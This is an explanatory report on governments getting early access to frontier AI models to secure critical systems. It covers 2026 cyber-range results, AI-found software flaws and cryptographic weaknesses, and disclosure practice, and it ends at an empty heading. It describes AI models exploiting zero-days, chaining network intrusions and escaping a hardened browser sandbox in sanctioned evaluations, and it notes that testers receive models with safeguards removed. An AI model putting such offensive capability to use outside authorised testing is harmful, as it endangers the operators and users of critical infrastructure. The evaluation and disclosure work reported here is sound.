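# Early government access to advanced AI for securing critical systems, and what a temporary lead is worth

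## What is early government access, and who is involved?

Early government access is an arrangement that lets a government use a new AI model, or receive the model's findings, before the developer releases the model more widely. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Governments grew more interested in it in 2026, when some of these models became good enough at breaking into software to threaten critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals and payments whose failure would endanger life, security or the economy.

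By April 2026, Anthropic, a US developer, had spent several weeks testing an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of software flaws that the makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A general release would have given criminals and hostile states the same ability, but shelving the model would have left the flaws for another model to find, perhaps at a less careful company. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model would not be generally released. Access would go first to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On the US government's role, Anthropic mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with officials. OpenAI was finishing a similar model that it also meant to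 give only to a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

### Three reasons to want access

People use "early access" for arrangements with different aims. A government may want early access to test a model for dangers, to repair its country's systems, or to have a capability its rivals lack.

Access for testing lets a government find out what the model could do in the wrong hands. Testers need a version that the public never gets, because a commercial model refuses many harmful requests and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model is able to do. Developers therefore often provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, as *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirmed in May 2026. The right recipient is a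 small technical body whose staff can judge whether an attack would work. It needs the model until testing is finished, and again after release if people find new ways to use it.

For defence, the model has to reach whoever can change the code or the equipment: software companies, the volunteers who maintain open-source programs, and the operators of plants and hospitals. Government is one of many owners of vulnerable systems. These recipients mostly need to send many queries to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and use it to examine their own systems. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs on a single operating system, at a total cost of under $20,000. A week of access is of little use, because each flaw found then has to be fixed. Anthropic warned in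 April that defending the world's systems might take years. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Sometimes a defender needs only the findings, without access to the model. In a joint statement with Anthropic on 5 December 2026, OpenAI said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. Sharing only the findings keeps a dangerous capability inside the company, but it also leaves the government dependent on what the company happened to examine. A report about web encryption doesn't help an electricity supplier that wants to know about the unusual controllers in its own substations.

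Exclusive access is valuable only while others lack it. The natural recipient is an intelligence service or a military command, which would want the whole model on its own classified network, where the developer could not monitor its queries. The arrangement has no natural end until a rival gets something equivalent. It also conflicts with defence, because a spy agency that wants to exploit a software flaw needs it to stay unpatched, which leaves every hospital at home that runs the same software vulnerable.

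There is little public evidence of exclusive arrangements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that the Pentagon agreed with seven AI companies in spring 2026 to use their systems on its classified networks, but it does not mention the Pentagon getting models earlier than other customers. A motive for such arrangements is still visible in Anthropic's April announcement, which is otherwise about repair but includes the argument that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

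### From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a system flaw that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw in an attack, and a patch is a software change that closes the flaw. Remediation is the whole process of removing a vulnerability, which includes confirming it, writing and testing a fix, and installing the fix on every affected system.

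Finding security holes used to be slow work for a few specialists, but Mythos Preview needed little instruction to do it. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of roughly a paragraph asking it to find a security hole. The model ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain a bug, and separate copies then started on the files ranked most likely. A copy would read the code, guess at a weakness, run the program to check the guess, and write a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy judged whether the reported flaw was real and mattered.

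After that, the work moves at human speed. Anthropic pays professional reviewers to check the most severe findings before it sends them to maintainers, so that maintainers are not overwhelmed with reports. In 89% of 198 reviewed reports, the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating. That is reassuring about the quality of the reports, though the reviewers were Anthropic's contractors and had seen only a small share of the findings. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found.

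Finders report flaws to software makers under a custom known as coordinated disclosure. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the ideal version. The finder tells the vendor privately, and the vendor confirms the flaw, says how long a patch will take, and agrees with the finder to publish on the same day. If a case involves many parties, a public agency may act as an intermediary. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists the stages for the United States: the agency collects reports, analyses them with the vendor, coordinates the patch, and gives affected users time to apply it before the details become public. Finders usually also set a deadline, because some vendors would otherwise never fix the flaw. Anthropic's deadline is 90 days plus a further 45.

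Releasing a patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and attack machines that have not yet been updated. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could also turn N-days into exploits.

The same discovery helps both sides because a good bug report shows how to fix a flaw and how to exploit it. For example, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that is known for its security and runs many firewalls. When two computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which ranges of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker could send a message that placed the start about two billion positions away, where the program's arithmetic wraps around from positive to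 negative numbers and two conditions that should exclude each other are both true. The program then tries to write to a memory location that doesn't exist, and the machine crashes.

Until recently, defenders had some protection because finding a flaw was easier than exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues measured how fast that gap closed. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was rerun with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, and the researchers found that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. If they are right, a developer cannot simply release a model that can patch flaws but not exploit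 them. The figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders could check few of them in April. Anthropic did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some of its undisclosed findings, which commit it to showing the details later.

Installing updates is harder in an industrial plant than in an office, where a laptop can update and restart overnight without disrupting anyone. The computers that open valves or switch circuits are operational technology, which is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* treats this equipment's performance, reliability and safety requirements as distinct. A restart can stop production, an update that the equipment's maker has not approved can void a certified configuration, and a faulty update can injure someone.

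Patching practice differs between machines even within one site. LMU's (2026) notes on plant security describe a scheme in which engineers' workstations get regular patches much like office computers, operators' screens get only vendor-approved patches, and controllers get patches only during an outage. Machines that still run Windows XP get no patches, and the operator protects them by other means, such as cutting them off from the wider network. These differences affect who needs to hear about a flaw. CERT/CC advises that for a phone app it may be enough to tell the developer, who can fix the flaw through an automatic update, whereas a flaw in critical infrastructure may call for coordination that extends to the organisations that run the equipment.

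### The bodies involved

Four US bodies and one British one recur in these arrangements.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications intelligence and also protects the government's classified and military networks. It is the only agency with an obvious use for all three kinds of access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, is a civilian agency with no spying role. It works with operators in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and its disclosure work extends to industrial control systems and medical devices, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president and coordinates cyber policy among the agencies. On 2 December 2026, the three jointly warned the public about the cryptographic weaknesses that AI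 companies had disclosed to them, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

A much smaller body in the Commerce Department does the testing. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), shifted its focus towards the commercial potential of AI while keeping the evaluations. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that, according to the Commerce Department, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence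 (CAISSI)*, its tasks are to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the centre's budget at a modest $10 million a year and reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

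The UK AI Security Institute also tests frontier models for the British government, and has about eight times the funding of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft has signed a testing agreement with the UK institute similar to the American one.

### The testing agreements, 2024 to May 2026

Formal early access in the United States began with testing. On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements as the first of their kind. Under them, the institute would get access to major new models before and after public release, take part in joint research on how to measure risks, and work with its British partner to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024),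 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding.

The arrangement survived a change of president, and more companies joined. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. It had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's directives, and a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that both were still running. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. This brings in expertise that a small centre could not afford to employ, but it also means that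 people from agencies with other interests in the model may see what it can do without its safeguards.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so the access was routine. It is harder to say how much protection it provided, because NIST did not break the total down by company or by whether the test came before release, and did not say whether any result had changed a developer's plans.

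The two announcements also don't specify how long a developer must wait for the testers, and they give the government no power to hold a model back. They provide no way for a water utility or a hospital to use a model early or learn what the model had found in their equipment. Executive Order 14409 came after these agreements, as did the voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House had completed that framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

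## Why might a government need a new AI capability before others have it?

A head start is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' first use of an equivalent one. The argument that a government should have one runs as follows:

1. The newest AI models find and exploit software flaws much faster than people could before.
2. Attackers will sooner or later have an equivalent.
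3. Removing a flaw from every affected system takes time, so defenders have to begin before attackers are ready.
4. Companies, left to the market, protect some important systems too little.
5. Governments hold systems, and intelligence about attackers, that AI developers cannot see.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that somebody on the defending side needs the capability early, and that could be Microsoft or a volunteer who maintains an open-source library. The other two premises are the ones that explain why a government needs it. The premise about speed has the best support, since a government institute, a developer and a private testing company have all measured it. The weakest premise is that governments know things about attackers that companies don't. Outsiders can't check most of it, and private firms did much of the publicly known investigation of the AI-driven attacks of 2026.

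### How good the models are at breaking in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

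A real attack chains many such steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated network that testers can attack without harming anyone. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes this range, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of four subnets and about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from a first look around to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across them all. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

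In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck, but the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had solved this simulated industrial control system.

AISI also estimates how fast the ability is growing, using a method explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It defines the length of each task in a set of narrower hacking tasks as the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI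 estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the length almost six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

These doubling times are rough. Only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test cannot measure the model's limit. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out. Data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks.

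By September, models had begun to reach the capability thresholds that developers themselves had set. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective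 sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and Irregular, a private testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, came to a more limited conclusion. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested the model on current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from the summer, solved 34. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two accounts may differ because the targets were different and because OpenAI's own experts led its trials. Both support the claim about speed, but Irregular's results suggest that "Critical" does not mean "able to break into anything".

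The newest result came on 1 December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research and has three separately managed groups of Windows machines. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the designers did not deliberately include a way in, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete path to the target.

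The models had to recover a scrambled copy of the research network's main administrator password. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, did it in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did it in all 11 runs that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on any earlier range.

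### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders monitoring traffic and no security software blocking attacks, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, an alarm may lead someone to unplug the machine. AISI concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

Zero Energy partly meets this objection because it runs automated protection on its machines, but it still has no security team. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a monitored network. Irregular's tests suggest that the models have improved least at stealth, since Astra scored 52% on tasks that involved evading detection and its predecessor scored 51%. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the machines lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards.

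The range also had a misconfigured router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that they began "from a position of assumed compromise". They had no passwords, but they did not have to get through the outer defences. The result therefore concerns what a model can do after it has a first foothold.

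The test is harder than real life in some ways, because Zero Energy lacks the forgotten servers, careless users and old software that most organisations have. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thinks the range may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

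Cyber ranges measure how well a model moves through a network, but a repair programme depends on how well it finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The evidence that models can find such flaws includes the thousands found by Mythos Preview and the zero-days reported by OpenAI and Irregular. This evidence comes mostly from developers and their contractors, but the software's maintainers can confirm each flaw themselves.

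### What attackers have already

Attackers are already using AI models that are less capable than the best ones. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools and lets the models carry out much of a break-in. Criminals and spies had used it since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to having administrator-level access in under three hours. On the attackers' installations that investigators examined, the most common models were cheap Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash family.

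The scale is easy to overstate. Several reports mention more than 2,250 customers of one backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that that figure counts attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

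ARTEX shows that attackers will use whatever AI they can get, but it is poor evidence that they already have an equivalent of Astra. The FBI found ARTEX most effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services, which a defender can find without an unreleased model. A head start is worth more against future attackers with stronger AI, and Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach Astra's level during 2027.

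Some of the attackers waiting for such a capability have had plans for years. US intelligence agencies have confirmed that hackers working for the Chinese state broke into American critical infrastructure on a large scale, and they judge that the hackers were preparing to disrupt it in a crisis or war. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) adds an economic reason to start early. An attacker can point an expensive model at one promising target, while a defender has to examine everything it owns. A cost of $168 a run will not deter anyone who wants to get into a single network, but a government with thousands of networks has to pay for many runs and then make the repairs.

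### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2017 a group of companies prepared a very large repair for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors, without telling the US government's computer emergency team. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. A malicious program could use those traces to work out passwords and other data it wasn't allowed to read.

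Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM about Meltdown and Spectre in June 2017 and gave them 90 days before it would publish (MacRumors, 2018). Alphabet, Google's parent company, later extended the deadline, and it left the chipmakers to decide whether to inform the government, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. More companies learned of the flaws as work continued. Amazon worked on protections for the Linux operating system and for Xen, a program that lets many customers share one machine. Microsoft told several antivirus makers weeks ahead, according to Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*, and there were also reports that Intel had informed Chinese companies before the US government.

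Intel told US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team, about the flaws on 3 January 2018, after the news site The Register had broken the story. This was about six months after Alphabet's warning, according to Reuters (2018), which drew on the companies' letters to Congress. The letters show what US-CERT heard from Intel, but not whether the NSA, for example, had found the flaws itself or heard of them from someone else.

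Intel said in its defence that no hacker had exploited the flaws and that it had followed disclosure guidelines supported by US-CERT. This defence has some merit, since every extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. But early notice is meant to allow preparation before attacks begin, so the absence of attacks is a poor reason to withhold it. Intel had also not analysed the danger to critical infrastructure, because it did not believe that the flaws could affect industrial control systems, an assumption that a government with its own engineers might have wanted to check.

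The late notice caused some visible problems. CERT first advised people to replace their processors, then told them to install patches instead, according to a news report that techyes reproduces. The chairmen of two congressional committees, John Thune and Greg Walden, wrote later in 2018 that poor coordination raises the risk for companies that "need to test patches extensively before applying them". Power stations and hospitals fit that description well. However, the critics did not identify an attack that earlier notice would have prevented, and the technology companies produced fixes without federal help.

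US-CERT would have benefited from a description of the flaws and a date, and did not need Project Zero's tools. The case therefore supports early access to findings more than early access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic shared their findings early with the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026. Keeping a flaw secret for six months would also be riskier now, because another company's model might find it in the meantime.

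### Could companies do this without the state?

Private companies already do much of this work. Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing, Irregular tests models on real products, and SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI build Zero Energy. Companies also track attackers. Microsoft attributed the attack on the backup service's customers to a group aligned with China, and CrowdStrike identified a Chinese espionage group that had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. Amazon recorded the use of ARTEX against decoy systems it had set up.

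Governments say they see more hostile activity than companies do. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in December 2024 that his centre could observe such activity through intelligence it gets as part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head*. Governments probably do see more, since companies may not lawfully intercept a foreign army's communications. But outsiders can't judge how much this intelligence adds, and a government can share it without having the model. An agency that knows which water companies a hostile state is probing can tell the developer or the water companies.

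The case for early access is stronger for securing systems than for intelligence, because no developer can examine a classified network without the government's permission. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that Mythos was reportedly able to break into the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. If that is accurate, only the government could have arranged the test, and only it can supervise the repairs. Public laboratories also own unusual equipment for testing repairs. NLR's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* describes a US facility that combines hardware on the scale of a power grid with simulation, so engineers can try out a security fix without touching live systems.

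The market premise is partly right. CSIS expects large technology companies to protect themselves and their users, because they have the money and the motive. It worries about open-source projects, small businesses, and the old control systems of local water and electricity suppliers. A utility bears only part of the cost of a blackout and its customers bear the rest, so it spends less on prevention than the total cost would justify. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, also expects developers to stop paying for other people's security eventually. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, he argues that companies that want to list on the stock market may find it hard to keep doing so.

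These arguments are plausible, but the policy analysts who make them do not measure how large the shortfall is. The arguments also support public funding more clearly than they support giving the government a model first. Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have the tools, even if some attackers get them too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) argues more directly for government access. It argues that American companies' lead in AI does nothing for federal systems until federal teams can use the models, and that agencies need a standing process for getting access to them. But it accepts that access around the time of release may be enough for some missions.

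### Is testing access enough?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that governments need only the testing access they had by May 2026. Testing does produce warnings. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch exposed systems within hours rather than days.

The warning's timing was less helpful. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI released the model mid-month, and the public warning followed on 1 December. OpenAI's safeguards restricted public access to the abilities AISI had measured, so the delay may have done no harm. But unless officials had warned them privately, operators learned of the result about two weeks after the model's release.

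Testers also work on invented companies, so an organisation that wants to know where its own systems are weak has to test them with a model. AISI did this with its own cloud platform. For under £150, one frontier model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An agency could run the same search with a model already on sale, and would lose by waiting only if an attacker with an equivalent model looked first.

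## What did AI discoveries in cryptography show about early warning?

The US government heard about the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 before the public did. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the details are still secret. By contrast, Intel told the government's computer emergency team about the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws only after the press had reported them.

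### What public-key cryptography protects

Two people who share a secret key can use it to scramble and unscramble their messages. A web browser and a bank that have never been in contact have no such key, and an eavesdropper could copy one sent openly. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with pairs of keys. The owner publishes one key and keeps the other private. Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) describes the two main uses of this method on the web. Key agreement lets the browser and the server establish a shared secret, and digital signatures help the browser verify the server's identity. An attacker who broke key agreement could read the traffic, and one who could forge signatures could pose as the bank, or as the maker of a pump controller sending out an update.

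Each method relies on a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying 53 by 61 takes a moment, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer, and the gap becomes enormous as the numbers grow. TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* explains that in RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key comes from the product of two large prime numbers and the private key from the primes themselves. Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that breaking the common 2,048-bit version would take many trillions of years. That figure assumes the best known methods of attack, and nobody has proved that a much faster one doesn't exist.

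A programmer can fix the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found by adding the missing check. A mathematical weakness is harder to remove because it affects every program that uses the method, even those written without mistakes. System owners have to replace the method, and both ends of a connection must support the replacement. Firefox has offered post-quantum encryption, which should resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones, since October 2024. Two years later, it protects only 52% of the secure connections that Firefox starts because many web servers don't support it yet, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. Many applications and devices also ship with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update each one separately, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Updates also can't protect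 messages that an attacker has already copied.

Longer keys sometimes give defenders more time. Early web encryption used 512-bit RSA keys, and the acceptable minimum rose to 1,024 bits in 2012 and 2,048 in 2014. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum methods.

### From private reports to a public warning

The two companies made their discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and OpenAI dates them only to "recent months". The first official public notice was the joint warning from the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director on 2 December. The three bodies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

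The NSA said in its own, sharper statement that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. That evening eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that it had been "briefed on something" and called it "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. OpenAI and Anthropic explained their part on 5 December.

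ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented the two government statements as a disagreement, but also quoted Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thought they were "answering different questions". He is probably right. An attack that only a rich state could afford, and only against a few targets, would not be widespread, but it would matter a great deal to the agency that protects military networks. Mozilla's engineers are planning for this kind of attack by assuming that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used cryptographic method, which they call an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. They are making a cautious guess, since nobody had told Mozilla what the discoveries were.

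The companies and the government have not said which cryptographic methods are affected, what resources an attack would require or whether the two companies found the same weakness. The companies are also withholding their own methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

Several cryptographers looking for clues, including Alfred Menezes and Filippo Valsorda, pointed to P-256, a widely used method based on the mathematics of elliptic curves, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. The NSA had told operators of sensitive systems to remove several methods that it doesn't approve for government use, but it did not say that any of them was broken. It had stopped recommending P-256 in 2015. Within two days of the warning, Google and Mozilla announced moves away from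 P-256. This is consistent with the cryptographers' guess but does not confirm it, and another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, saw no sign that the browser makers believed P-256 could be broken in practice.

### Anthropic's published papers were about something else

On 30 November, two days before the official warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some problems about lattices seem hard even for quantum computers. Two of the three post-quantum standards that NIST issued in August 2024 rely on these problems being hard. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*, those two are ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, the main standard for signatures, while the third is a backup for signatures that uses different mathematics.

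One paper gave a quantum algorithm that solves some of these lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only when the keys are much larger than any in use. At key sizes in use, it is slower than other attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that structure.

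The secret findings concern older methods already in use, and both companies say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Mozilla understands them to be an advance in "classical" code-breaking, so an attacker would not need a quantum computer. A US official confirmed that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the published one, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

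An operator who confused the two might believe that AI had broken the new standards, put off adopting them, and keep using the methods that the secret findings weaken. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic confirmam descoberta de falhas na criptografia da internet* (2026) reports that NIST reviewed the published results and reaffirmed its confidence in its standards on 3 December. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, advised organisations to continue the transition. It also recommended systems that can switch methods quickly, in case a later result does damage the new standards.

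### How early is early enough?

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test for whether an organisation is moving to new cryptography in time. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years migration will take, and Z the number of years until someone can break the current method. Data are exposed if

X + Y > Z.

Suppose, for illustration, that X is 10 years, Y is 5 and Z is 12. The organisation encrypts its last record with the old method in year 5, and that record must stay secret until year 15. The method breaks in year 12, so anyone who kept a copy can read the record for the last 3 years in which it should be secret. Records encrypted today are safe because they need to stay secret only until year 10. Only records encrypted after year 2 are exposed, so an organisation that finished migrating in two years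 would avoid the problem.

The rule assumes that somebody is collecting the encrypted data now to read it later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. The rule applies to secrets rather than signatures. A forged signature is mainly useful while systems still accept the old method, so signatures are at risk when Y alone is greater than Z.

An AI discovery can reduce Z without anyone outside the laboratory noticing. If Z fell from 12 years to 8 in the example, the exposure would grow from 3 years to 7. Even if an organisation migrated overnight, an attacker who had copied today's records could read them for 2 years before their secrecy expired. A warning cannot protect data that an adversary already holds, but it can persuade organisations to shorten Y, and each month they start sooner reduces the amount of data at risk.

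OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years to migrate their own systems, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. If Y were half a year in the original example, X + Y would be 10.5, which is less than 12, so nothing would be exposed. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement, until the end of 2031 to move them to post-quantum signatures, and until 2035 to move the rest. Counting from December 2026, Y is about 4 years for the 2030 deadline and 9 years for the 2035 deadline. With X and Z unchanged, that would leave 2 and 7 years of exposure, although the systems that move last may hold data that need less protection. Britain's targets are similar, with high-priority systems due by 2031 and everything by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings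 leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

The companies know what the weaknesses are, so their hurry is some evidence that Z is shorter than most people had assumed. The evidence isn't strong, because companies that have just told everyone else to hurry would look foolish if they took five years themselves, and because software on their own servers is far easier to change than a controller in a substation.

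### Acting on a warning without the details

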